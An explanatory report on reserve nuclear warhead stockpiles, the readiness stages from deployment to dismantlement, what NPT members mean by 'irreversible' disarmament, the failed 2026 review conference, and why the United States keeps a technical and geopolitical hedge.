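# Irreversible nuclear disarmament and reserve warhead stockpiles

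## What is a reserve of nuclear warheads, and why does it sit badly with disarmament?

A reserve of nuclear warheads is a stock of complete, usable weapons that a state keeps in guarded storage, apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. It is also called a hedge because it insures the state against a defect in a deployed type of warhead or worsening relations with a rival. The United States and Russia keep the two largest reserves. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world's nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Almost 86 percent belonged to the United States and Russia, and only about a third of those were on missiles or at air bases.

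Both countries belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article VI commits states with nuclear weapons to negotiate in good faith to halt the arms race and eliminate the weapons completely, according to a glossary in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. Members of the treaty have also promised that their cuts will be irreversible. They dispute the word's exact meaning, but it points to cuts that would be hard, slow and costly to undo, and whose reversal could be detected. Reserve warheads are valuable to their owner because they can go back into use, which directly conflicts with that promise. Under a possible treaty on artificial intelligence, states would face the same choice between destroying surplus AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and storing them in case the treaty collapses.

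How realistic reuse is depends on how far a warhead has moved out of service. A government can halt the process at several stages, and the work needed to reverse it varies greatly between them.

### Warheads and what carries them

A warhead is of little military use without a delivery vehicle, the missile or aircraft that carries it to its target. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons*, a handbook chapter from 2020, classifies American weapons by delivery vehicle. Strategic weapons travel on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles or heavy bombers. All others, such as bombs for fighter aircraft and warheads for shorter-range missiles, are non-strategic, or tactical.

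Many long-range missiles can carry several warheads and send each to a different target. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of the Federation of American Scientists' long-running Nuclear Notebook series of estimates, reports that Russia's Yars missile holds up to three warheads and that the much older SS-18 is thought to hold up to ten. These missiles can also fly partly loaded. A state that takes two warheads off a Yars still has the missile, with two empty places on it, and may still have the two warheads.

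### Off the missile and into storage

The W76 warhead entered American service in 1978 and arms the Trident missiles on the Navy's submarines. It is deployed while it is on a missile. Independent analysts also count weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed, because crews could load them quickly. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, instead counted one warhead for each bomber, regardless of how many weapons were stored at its base. This is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher than the treaty's limit of 1,550 a side.

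Once the Navy removes the W76 and stores it intact, the warhead can become part of the reserve. The Department of Defense sorts its stored warheads by readiness. An "active hedge" warhead keeps all its parts, including its supply of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion. Tritium decays, so technicians replace it at intervals. They remove the tritium from an "inactive hedge" warhead and return the gas to a national store. They may also put off replacing other short-lived parts, such as batteries and neutron generators, until the weapon is needed again. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, sets deadlines for making both kinds ready to deploy. Warheads in the "inactive reserve" receive no upgrades and serve as long-term insurance against technical failure.

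To reverse this step, crews must transport and mount an active warhead, while an inactive one needs tritium and fresh parts first. Loading time then depends on the delivery vehicle. For Russia, Kristensen and colleagues estimate hours or days to arm the bombers, months to load the submarines fully and perhaps several years to change the loading of every ICBM. An American general, Franklin Blaisdell, gave a similar ranking for US forces in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Responsive Force* (2002): days for bombers, months for submarines and "a year or so" for ICBMs. ICBMs take longest because crews must haul heavy equipment to each missile under guard. Blaisdell's rule of thumb was about one missile a week, which is hard to reconcile with his "year or so" if several hundred missiles need reloading.

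### Retired, but still whole

To retire a warhead, the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, first removes it from the stockpile on paper. The warhead then joins a queue for dismantlement, where it may remain intact for many years.

The fullest public account of this stage is *Nuclear Weapons* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of its details are dated, but it shows how loosely the word "retired" can be used. Some retired weapons were in what officials called managed retirement. They had left the stockpile but had not yet been approved for dismantlement, and they were maintained so that the military could reactivate them after a catastrophic failure elsewhere. The original model of the W76 was among them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains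 American warheads, was refurbishing the type, and planners wanted to keep the old warheads available until the refurbished ones had proved reliable. Defense officials told GAO that no formal criteria existed for deciding when that had happened.

Even weapons that the council had released for dismantlement sometimes returned to the stockpile. GAO found that NNSA planned to reinstate about 9 percent of the weapons retired before fiscal year 2009. Each year NNSA takes sample warheads apart to check their condition, and returning a retired warhead to the stockpile costs less than rebuilding a sample. The practice left the size of the stockpile unchanged, but it shows that bringing warheads out of retirement was routine.

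Reactivation would require a decision by the council, new tritium and other short-lived parts, a safety check and transport by secure truck. An inactive reserve warhead needs roughly the same work, which suggests that reactivation would take months for a small number of warheads and longer for hundreds. The warheads would also need a delivery system. The W84, a cruise-missile warhead, was kept in managed retirement as a candidate for a new missile but was eventually dismantled. Dismantling all 400 took about 15 years (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026).

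### Taken apart

Dismantlement is the first step that changes the weapon itself. Every American warhead has two stages. The first contains the pit, a hollow core usually made of plutonium or of plutonium and uranium, surrounded by high explosive. When the explosive detonates, it crushes the pit and starts a fission reaction. The energy from that reaction sets off the second stage, which sits in a sealed can and may contain highly enriched uranium.

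Technicians dismantle warheads at the Pantex Plant in Texas. They remove the nuclear package from its casing, then separate the explosive from the pit. NNSA counts the weapon as dismantled at that point, without requiring that any nuclear part be destroyed. Pantex puts the pit back into storage, burns the explosive in the open air, and sends the second stage to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee.

To undo this, NNSA would have to bring the nuclear parts together again, supply new explosive and reassemble the weapon. Pantex has the skills, since it regularly rebuilds some of the warheads it opens for inspection, but its capacity is limited. In the 1990s the plant took apart 1,000 to 2,000 warheads a year, often several at once in a single room. It later stopped working on several in one room for safety reasons, and more recent designs take longer to open. In 2023 it dismantled 69 warheads, the fewest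 in any year since the 1990s. Reassembly would need the same rooms and certified technicians as dismantlement, and technicians lose their certification for a type of weapon after a year without working on it. Restoring one warhead might take months, and restoring a force of several hundred would almost certainly take years.

The Department of Defense says its aging nuclear weapons "cannot be replaced once dismantled". It is referring to the lack of a production line for new warheads since the early 1990s, and this is a fair description of recent American practice. It is weaker as a guarantee to others that dismantlement is permanent, because the parts that are hardest to make survive the process.

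### The pit and its plutonium

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that roughly 20,000 pits from dismantled American warheads are stored at Pantex, and perhaps 4,000 second stages at Y-12. NNSA keeps some pits for possible reuse and some as a strategic plutonium reserve, and intends to dispose of others.

A country with a stored pit can skip the hardest part of making a bomb. In 2002 John Gordon, then head of NNSA, told a Senate committee that the United States could not then build and certify pits. Reusing old nuclear components, by contrast, is established practice. The new B61-12 bomb, for example, contains a modified version of the nuclear package from an earlier B61. But the work is slow, at least in peacetime. The first refurbished W76, with its original nuclear components, entered the stockpile in 2008, and NNSA expected to finish refurbishing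 the type in 2019. A country in a hurry would presumably go faster, but it would still need years.

The last step is disposition, which turns the plutonium into a form that is hard to use in weapons again. A state that changed its mind would have to recover and purify the metal, or find a new supply, then manufacture a new pit. Gordon's 2002 targets give some idea of the time involved. He wanted NNSA, with its factories in good repair, to be able to start producing new components in about three years and complete new warheads in about five. Those were goals for an established nuclear power, and they excluded the time needed to recover the plutonium. Highly enriched uranium can also leave the weapons program as fuel for the Navy's reactors, which permanently destroy the uranium they burn.

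### The stocks in 2026

The latest editions of the Nuclear Notebook put the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in February 2026 and the Russian one at about 4,400 in March. These figures include deployed and reserve warheads but not retired ones.

| Country | Deployed | Reserve | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
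| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |

The two reserve figures are not quite comparable. Only about 810 of Russia's stored warheads are strategic. The other 1,794 are non-strategic weapons, which Russia is thought to routinely keep in central depots, away from their launchers, in peacetime. Few of them are in storage because an arms cut took them off a missile. The American reserve of strategic warheads is much larger than Russia's.

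The estimates are also more reliable for the United States than for Russia. In 2024 the US government disclosed that it had 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in September 2023, close to the 3,708 that Kristensen and colleagues had estimated. Russia publishes nothing comparable. In March 2026 US Strategic Command estimated that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, some 2,600 of them strategic, which agrees closely with the Notebook on strategic weapons. Kristensen and colleagues do not claim high confidence in their estimate of non-strategic warheads, which they raised after the American announcement. Russia stopped supplying treaty data after September 2022, so estimates of its strategic forces will probably become less reliable too.

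New START limited deployed strategic warheads but not reserve or retired ones. American defense officials told GAO they would meet its ceiling by moving warheads from deployed status into the hedge, with no significant change in the size of the stockpile. They did not expect to retire any weapons as a result of the treaty until new production plants were running, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Officials had reasoned similarly in the early 2000s, when President George W. Bush announced that deployed forces would fall from 6,000 warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. They said many of the removed weapons would go into long-term storage and cautioned that the cuts had to be reversible.

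## What have states promised by "irreversible" disarmament?

In 2000 the United States and the other members of the NPT agreed that the principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament and arms reductions. Soon afterwards, American officials said that their country's cuts had to be reversible. The NPT's members did not define irreversibility in 2000 and have not done so since. Governments have used the word to mean quite different things, and whether keeping a warhead in storage breaks the promise depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

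### From surplus plutonium to a general principle

The word "irreversibility" does not appear in the NPT. It came out of talks between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War. The talks dealt first with destroying missiles and then with fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, gives a detailed history of the term.

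In January 1994 presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin launched a program called Safeguards, Transparency and Irreversibility, with a joint working group to carry it out. The group was to arrange exchanges of data on warheads and fissile material, work out how to verify dismantlement, and control the material that came out of dismantled weapons. But it defined irreversibility only as keeping fissile material that a state had declared surplus to its military needs out of new weapons. Diluting uranium into reactor fuel would meet that standard, and so would leaving plutonium pits whole in monitored storage.

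In May 1995 the two presidents asked for a formal agreement on data exchange and mutual monitoring of storage sites. Russia ended the group's work that autumn. Mayhew and colleagues, one of whom had negotiated arms treaties for Moscow, trace the collapse to the issue of warheads. Russia considered its stored warheads more sensitive than its stored pits and, except for a short period between 1991 and 1994, resisted outside scrutiny of them. Work on fissile material continued under other agreements. Under one from 1993, Russia was to dilute 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium for American power stations. The two countries therefore gained practical experience in making surplus material hard to reuse, but very little in dealing with stored warheads.

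Members of the NPT used the word much more generally. At their 2000 review conference, a meeting held about every five years, they adopted 13 practical steps for carrying out Article VI. Step 5 applied the principle of irreversibility to "nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures". This wording is broad enough to cover cuts that stop well short of elimination, such as a treaty that lowers the number of deployed warheads, but it does not specify what would make such a cut irreversible.

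The members returned to the subject in 2010 with a 64-point action plan. In Action 2, all members, including those without nuclear weapons, committed to apply irreversibility, verifiability and transparency when implementing their treaty obligations. Action 17 was more concrete and much closer to the 1994 definition. It encouraged states to support legally binding verification, through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that surplus fissile material would leave military use irreversibly. It applied to material that "each nuclear-weapon State" had designated as no longer required, so the owner again decides what is surplus. The NPT recognizes five such states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

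According to a United Nations summary of members' views, the five nuclear-weapon states also committed themselves to reduce and ultimately eliminate all types of nuclear weapons, "deployed and non-deployed", which includes stored warheads. The word "ultimately" leaves the timing open. Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty* (2021), a working paper for the next conference, acknowledges that members disagree about whether the steps of 2000 and the plan of 2010 bind them at all.

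### The failed conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The 2010 plan is still the most recent one the members have agreed on. Review conferences decide by consensus, and the last three failed to reach it, though never because of irreversibility. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The abandoned drafts from 2015 and 2022 both reaffirmed the principle of irreversibility.

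Irreversibility attracted more attention before the 2026 conference. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) included a joint statement on the principle among the noteworthy statements from the 2025 preparatory session in its briefing book for delegates. At the conference, the second revision of the draft outcome had a clause in its preamble that linked irreversibility specifically to Article VI. Delegates discussed the clause on 18 May, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). The Russian delegate called it unacceptable to single out Article VI and proposed that the principles apply to all obligations under the treaty. Iran wanted more emphasis on the nuclear-weapon states.

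Russia's proposal closely resembled Action 2, so Russia could fairly have presented it as a return to agreed language. The duty falls mainly on five states, but the proposal would have spread it across all 191 members, most of which have no warheads to give up.

Three days later the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a much shorter text. He had cut the preamble from 19 clauses to 7 and removed every reference to New START, including a call on the United States and Russia to keep to its limits (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). The new draft only "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, whereas members had previously reaffirmed them. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) treats that change of verb as part of a steady erosion of those commitments.

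The last draft, CRP.2/Rev.4, followed on 22 May. By then the negotiators had dropped passages on halting the production of fissile material and on dismantling or converting the plants that make it, according to the press summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Neither that summary nor Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), an account of the final day, mentions irreversibility, so it is unclear whether the last draft kept the clause.

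Viet never put the text to a decision, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear program. Even a successful conference might not have done much for irreversibility. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. The next review conference is due in 2031, so the 2010 wording will have stood for at least 21 years.

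### What governments call irreversible

The agreed texts do not define the term, so the best guide to what governments mean by it is how they use it. Norway and the United Kingdom reviewed the reports that members submit on their own progress and found that all five nuclear-weapon states had used the term, for the following purposes.

| State | Year of report | What it connected with irreversibility |
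|---|---|---|
| United States | 2015 | Briefing China, France and the United Kingdom, together with Russia, on verification; the denuclearization of North Korea |
| Russia | 2015 | Further reductions, subject to "the strategic situation" |
| France | 2015 | Dismantling its plants for weapons material and its Pacific test site; dismantling North Korea's facilities |
| China | 2019 | Cuts that the states with the largest arsenals should make |
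| United Kingdom | 2019 | Verification that would give confidence in disarmament; the denuclearization of North Korea |

None of these states applied the word "irreversible" to its own stored warheads. In the same reports, the United States and Russia described in detail how they were disposing of surplus uranium and plutonium, the activity that best fits the 1994 definition, but they did not call it irreversible. France gave the most tangible example. It put the cost of dismantling its production plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte at €6 billion, and restoring them would presumably be expensive too. But closing those plants limits what France can make in future and does not reduce its existing weapons.

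Governments have set a much higher standard for North Korea. In 2019, seventy countries endorsed a statement urging it to completely and irreversibly abandon all its nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and related programs. Probably none of them would consider a North Korean warhead irreversibly disarmed because it had been taken off a missile and stored in a guarded bunker.

The Non-Aligned members of the NPT, a large group of mostly developing countries, have taken the clearest position of any group of members against counting storage as disarmament by any state. In a 2015 working paper, they wrote that reductions in deployment and operational status "cannot substitute for irreversible cuts in, and the total elimination of, nuclear weapons". Norway and the United Kingdom found wider support for this position, with many members not regarding the separation of a warhead from its missile as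 necessarily irreversible.

The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) found a gap even in the narrow promise about surplus material. The nuclear-weapon states place this material under IAEA safeguards voluntarily, and the coalition objected in 2012 that they can withdraw it and use it in weapons.

Mayhew and colleagues, who consulted a group of member governments, describe the principle of irreversibility as uncontroversial among NPT members. They add that since 2000 most members have understood it roughly as the 1994 working group did, to mean that material removed from weapons is not used in weapons again. The Non-Aligned statement goes further because it concerns the weapons themselves. A government could hold both views by treating control of the material as the minimum that irreversibility requires.

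### Does a stored warhead break the promise?

The 1994 definition does not cover reserve warheads. It bars only plutonium declared surplus from use in new weapons, and the owner of a reserve warhead has not declared its plutonium surplus. The same may be true of a retired warhead waiting for dismantlement. The test is undemanding, since a state can pass it by declaring nothing. Its merit is that the two largest nuclear powers agreed on it and then tried it on real material.

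Another tradition defines irreversibility in terms of delivery vehicles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, using set destruction procedures and inspections. Negotiators concentrated on missiles because they are bigger than warheads, easier to count and usually more expensive. By this standard, a stored warhead matters only if something can carry it. Removing warheads from missiles that stay in service is therefore reversible, because the missiles still have room for them.

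The standard is too lenient when the missile is also gone. American planners kept the W84 warhead intact for years in case they needed it for a new missile. Mayhew and colleagues point out that nearly all delivery vehicles outside the American and Russian strategic forces can also carry conventional weapons, so states are unlikely to destroy them all for nuclear disarmament.

Most specialists now prefer to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A 2011 study for the Swiss government by VERTIC, a research group that works on treaty verification, measured it by the cost and difficulty of rearming and described a spectrum of five possible end states of disarmament. In the most irreversible of these, a state gives up its entire nuclear infrastructure and disposes of all its fissile material. A 2018 paper from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) also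 considered how long rearming would take and how likely others would be to detect it. The paper proposed aiming for "adequate irreversibility" because perfect irreversibility is technically unachievable.

Moving a warhead into the active reserve is easy to reverse by all of these measures. Returning it to service costs little and is technically simple, and for bombers it may take only hours or days. Detection has also become less likely because on-site inspections under New START have ended. Dismantling the warhead would make the reduction harder to reverse, and converting its plutonium would make it harder still.

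Mayhew and colleagues' list of steps includes removing warheads from delivery systems that inspectors have confirmed are disabled, and monitoring the stored warheads or pits. More demanding steps include destroying pits and closing the factories that make them. Storing a warhead in a bunker could therefore count as modest progress if outsiders could monitor it, but they have no such access to the American and Russian reserves.

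On a spectrum, a warhead reserve can be ranked as less irreversible than dismantled parts, but nobody can use the spectrum to establish a breach until governments agree on how much irreversibility is adequate.

Some approaches also cover the people and institutions that could build another weapon. Mayhew and colleagues call these the "echoes" of a weapons program and consider them perhaps the hardest part to deal with, because a government that closes a laboratory can hardly erase what the staff know. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, reflects part of this thinking by requiring states to eliminate or irreversibly convert their weapons facilities. A reserve would defeat the purpose of such a measure, because a state with complete warheads in storage does not need a factory to rearm. France has dismantled its production plants, at great expense, and is still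 a nuclear power.

The most political reading of irreversibility emerged from four meetings of officials and experts at Wilton Park, a British conference center, between 2022 and 2025. Participants in 2022 spoke of "sustainable confidence", and those in 2023 of a gradual process that builds trust and attaches consequences to reversal. On this view, disarmament lasts as long as states see no reason to rearm and expect others to respond if one of them does. A small, declared stock of spares to replace a faulty warhead type might be compatible with that. A stock kept in case relations deteriorate is much harder to defend, because its owner is preparing for a loss of confidence.

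The wording of step 5 is the hardest to reconcile with keeping reserves. A treaty limit on deployed warheads is plainly a reduction measure, and American officials intended their reductions to be reversible. However, the members never settled how strictly irreversibility applies at each stage. Norway and the United Kingdom, the latter a nuclear-weapon state, accept that few if any steps can be wholly irreversible, and suggest applying the principle where it is practicable and adds value. A government could therefore argue that storage is an interim stage before dismantlement. That argument is reasonable for a shrinking queue of retired warheads, but not for a reserve the government means to keep.

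### Is a shared definition needed?

Because "irreversible" can be read in so many ways, each government can choose a reading that suits its own arsenal. According to the survey by Mayhew and colleagues, several contributors to a 2023 essay collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wanted to prevent this. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued that work on irreversibility needs an agreed vision or definition to progress. Irma Arguello argued that irreversible disarmament is impossible without one. David Santoro also wanted a shared vision, but thought it could be partial and open to revision.

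Alice Spilman thought a single, detailed picture of an irreversibly disarmed world was neither necessary nor possible, and that leaving it out would give negotiators more freedom to put the idea into practice. Tanya Ogilvie-White called the principle of irreversibility "neither complicated nor ambiguous" and complained that it had become a "distant and abstract goal". If she is right, the long search for a definition is partly a way of avoiding an obligation that everyone understands.

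The IAEA's rules offer a useful precedent. Inspectors can stop monitoring nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable", a term the drafters probably left undefined on purpose. IAEA members discussing future safeguards in the mid-1960s had already noted that recovering material might be technically possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. In 1989, consultants tried to turn this into technical criteria but could not settle what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice. Two IAEA staff members proposed criteria in 1991 but conceded that no single rule could cover every kind of waste.

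This partly supports Spilman, since safeguards have functioned for decades with a vague term at their center. But the IAEA applies that term to particular batches of material, while no institution has the authority to decide whether a particular reduction in warheads is irreversible enough. The states that own the warheads therefore benefit from the vagueness.

Other critics think the whole subject slows disarmament. Johann Kellerman, in a paper for the 2023 Wilton Park meeting, asked whether the search for a shared definition was diverting energy from disarmament itself. The history of the 1990s partly supports this concern. Washington and Moscow agreed to dilute 500 tons of weapons uranium the year before their working group produced any definition of irreversibility, and the agreement lasted longer than the group.

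John Gower and Christine Parthemore made a more fundamental objection in 2021, arguing that the principle "restricts progress to what can be agreed by the P5", the five nuclear-weapon states. If every step must be permanent, governments may refuse useful steps that they would take on a trial basis.

Norway and the United Kingdom do not ask for full irreversibility at every stage of disarmament. Hassan Elbahtimy, a co-author of the VERTIC study, similarly prefers to talk of enhancing irreversibility rather than achieving it. Under either approach, a state could take warheads off its missiles now and negotiate their destruction later.

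The later negotiation may never happen. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced parallel cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, without binding obligations or verification. Mikhail Gorbachev offered follow-up talks on a treaty, but the United States declined. According to Mayhew and colleagues, Russia had lost interest in the idea by 1994. Russia's non-strategic warheads are still outside any treaty.

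## Why does the United States keep warheads in reserve?

The United States keeps warheads in reserve as a technical hedge, in case a warhead type proves defective, and as a geopolitical hedge, in case a rival becomes more hostile. It faced both dangers throughout the Cold War but didn't keep a large stock of spare warheads, because its factories could make new ones. It began to rely on a reserve when it stopped production.

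### Stored warheads in place of factories

Gates and Bodman (2008), the secretaries of defense and energy under President George W. Bush, give the fullest official account of the change in *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*. They explain that until the late 1980s, the country depended on a large deployed force and on laboratories and plants in constant operation. Designers expected a warhead to last 10 to 15 years, after which the plants replaced it with a newer type. The plants could also quickly fix a type that developed a serious fault. Boyd (2014), in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, counts more than 65 warhead types between 1945 and 1992, about one every nine months.

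This system stopped within about four years. In 1989 the government shut Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium pits, after it broke regulations. President George H. W. Bush stopped all development and production of warheads in 1991 and 1992, and Bill Clinton announced an indefinite moratorium on nuclear tests in 1993. Gates and Bodman trace the reserve directly to these events. With no new warheads being made, the only replacements available were those removed from missiles because of arms cuts.

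The Clinton administration made keeping warheads in reserve official policy in 1994, in the first Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of what the country's nuclear forces are for and how large they should be. The administration's "lead and hedge" strategy was to lead in reducing deployed weapons while keeping many of the removed warheads, and enough room on missiles and bombers to put them back. In *Implementing the Hedge Strategy in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, a history and analysis from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Miles (2019) writes that the main worry in 1994 was that Russia would turn away from democracy and become threatening again, so the reserve had a political purpose from the beginning.

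Under the 2001 review, the United States kept the reserve, but planners stopped basing the size of the deployed force on the number of targets in Russia. President George W. Bush's goal of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads rested partly on the judgment that Russia was no longer an immediate threat. If that judgment proved wrong, Gates and Bodman wrote, the country could reverse its reductions far more cheaply and quickly than it could build new weapons.

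In 2004 the Defense Department and NNSA calculated how many warheads this force required in total. They counted deployed warheads, spares for maintenance, warheads that NNSA would destroy in testing, and a hedge of warheads that could replace unreliable ones or enlarge the force. They concluded that the stockpile could shrink by more than 40 percent by 2012 and still include this hedge, and President Bush approved the cut.

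### The plan to go back to factories

The 2001 review also offered a way to do without most of the reserve. It called for a "responsive infrastructure", meaning laboratories and plants that could repair, modify or build warheads soon after the need arose. According to *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure* (Scheber, 2025), the Pentagon expected to have it within a decade. Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, gave timelines of one year to fix a problem in the stockpile, 18 months to adapt an existing weapon, and three to four years to design and produce a new one.

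In 2007 and 2008 Gates and Bodman tied these plans to the size of the reserve. They wanted to develop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a design with wider margins for error that the laboratories could certify without a nuclear test. Once enough of these were in service, the government could retire some or all of the warheads it was keeping against technical faults. Until the plants were proven to work, it would need more reserve warheads than it would otherwise want. At 80 new pits a year, the top of their planned range, replacing a stockpile of 3,500 warheads would have taken until 2066. Kristensen's commentary, *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era "Lead and Hedge" Strategy*, found a great deal of hedging in their paper and hardly any leadership.

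The United States never built the replacement warhead, but the Obama administration still maintained in its 2010 review that the country could begin to give up large numbers of stored warheads as the plants recovered. Boyd objected that this exchange of warheads for production capacity did not seem to be based on rigorous analysis, and that officials defined "responsive" in vague and incompatible ways. He also doubted that the plants could meet Brooks's deadlines. Converting an existing bomb into the earth-penetrating B61-11 had taken nearly two years in the mid-1990s, when the plants and laboratories were in much better shape.

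Later assessments support his doubts. In 2025 Scheber, who wants the plants restored urgently, still thought a responsive infrastructure was years away, perhaps a decade. *America's Strategic Deterrent*, Peters's 2026 assessment for the Heritage Foundation, reports that NNSA was nine years behind schedule on new pits as of 2025. The plants have never been ready, though successive governments have promised to shrink the reserve once they are.

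### How large must a technical hedge be?

The most specific public rules for sizing the reserve date from 2013, when President Obama issued new employment guidance, which the military uses to plan for nuclear war. The Pentagon's report to Congress, which Miles quotes, called for enough undeployed weapons to cover the failure of "any single weapon type or delivery system at a time". Planners were to look first for a substitute on the same leg of the triad of ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers. If the stockpile did not allow that, they could load extra warheads on another leg.

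As a simplified example, suppose one leg of the nuclear triad carries two warhead types, A and B, with 200 of each deployed. Planners want 400 working warheads even if a design fault disables every warhead of one type, including those in storage.

| Source of replacements | Reserve needed | Working force if type A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spares of the same type only | 200 A and 200 B, total 400 | 200 |
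| The other type on the same leg | 200 A and 200 B, total 400 | 400 |
| A third type, C, on another leg | 200 C | 400 |

Backing each warhead with a spare of its own type takes 400 spares. These would help if only one batch were faulty, but a design flaw would affect the spares too. Letting each type replace the other protects against a design flaw in one type, but planners still need 400 spares, with 200 Bs in case A fails and 200 As in case B fails. If they kept only 100 of each, they would be 100 short whichever type failed.

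Using the other leg as backup allows a smaller reserve. Because the rule assumes one failure at a time, the same 200 spare Cs can cover either A or B, provided the other leg has room for 200 more warheads. Deployed Cs would also need cover. If 200 Cs were deployed and all three types could replace one another, 100 spares of each type would be enough, or 300 spares for a force of 600. In general, the more types that can substitute for one another, the smaller the reserve can be.

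The rule about delivery systems requires a larger reserve. If the same missile carries both A and B and that missile fails, none of the 400 warheads can be delivered, and restoring the number would take 400 replacements on another leg of the triad. A reserve sized for the failure of one warhead type would also be too small if two types failed together.

The actual stockpile makes it difficult to replace one type of warhead with another from the same leg. American submarines carry the W76 and the W88, but according to Scheber, the government stopped producing the W88 after completing only about a third of the planned number. If the W76 failed, the Navy would therefore struggle to replace it with W88s alone, which may be one reason the guidance allowed other legs to help compensate.

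Using one leg of the force to cover for another restores the number of warheads but may not restore what they could do. The 2018 review told planners to protect particular qualities of the force, including its ability to survive a first strike and to respond promptly. A bomber on its runway is easier to destroy than a submarine at sea, and it takes hours to reach its target. A planner who insists that replacements match the performance of the lost warheads will want more spares on the same leg, and so a larger reserve.

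### Spare places and the geopolitical hedge

A geopolitical hedge depends on both stored warheads and unused places for them on missiles and bombers. Planners count the unused places and the stored warheads that fit them. The deployed force can grow by no more than the smaller of the two numbers.

In the example, suppose that 100 missiles carry types A and B, with four warheads on each missile and room for eight. The 400 empty places match the 400 spares that planners keep so that either type can replace the other if one fails. If relations with a rival broke down while both types were working, the state could load the spares and double its force to 800 warheads. The Navy's Trident missiles have similar figures. Hans Kristensen told The Washington Times (2022) that they carried four or five warheads on average and could hold eight. He also counted the extra warheads for the Minuteman III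 ICBM and all the bombers' weapons as part of the hedge.

A spare B can therefore replace a faulty A or be deployed alongside a working one, but not both. If type A failed during a crisis, the state would use its 200 spare Bs to get back to 400 warheads. Its spare As would be useless, so it would have no working spares left to expand its arsenal.

The Obama administration accepted that limitation in 2013. It sized the reserve for technical failures alone and judged that the same warheads would also be enough to enlarge the force if political conditions changed. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* noted that the new guidance let the administration plan for fewer stored warheads. Miles criticizes the administration for offering no analysis to support its judgment and for considering only faults in American weapons. It left out technical advances by an adversary, such as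 air defenses that could stop American cruise missiles.

His criticism is fair, since the number of warheads needed to replace a faulty type is not necessarily related to the number needed to deter a hostile Russia. The decision was still a sensible way to economize if the two emergencies are unlikely to coincide. However, it did little to reassure a rival, because a warhead stored for technical reasons can fill an empty place on a missile as well as any other warhead.

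The geopolitical hedge suits a long decline in relations much better than a sudden confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. William Perry, a former defense secretary, testified that the United States could rapidly add thousands of warheads to its forces, but Boyd thinks officials exaggerate the speed. Because the military has few trained crews, vehicles and sets of equipment, he doubts that it could load enough warheads to affect a crisis lasting weeks or even several months. Gates and Bodman likewise expected a significant increase to take at least a few years.

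### Which warheads are kept ready?

Only part of the reserve is in working order. The Department of Defense's handbook lists six readiness states for warheads, including active hedge, inactive hedge and inactive reserve. The states differ mainly in whether a warhead's short-lived parts are installed.

| Readiness state | Purpose | Short-lived parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Active ready | Wartime use, on missiles or available for aircraft | Installed |
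| 2. Active hedge | Replacing faulty warheads or enlarging the force | Installed |
| 3. Active logistics | Keeping maintenance moving | Tritium parts installed or held at the same base |
| 4. Inactive hedge | Same as active hedge | Tritium parts removed before they expire; others may lapse |
| 5. Inactive logistics | Spares and test samples, some partly disassembled | Same as inactive hedge |
| 6. Inactive reserve | Long-term cover for faults in refurbished warheads | Same as inactive hedge |

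States 2 and 4 make up the hedge itself. The handbook assigns both technical and geopolitical purposes to each state, with no separate category of spares for either purpose. Active and inactive hedge warheads differ in how soon they must be ready, whatever the emergency.

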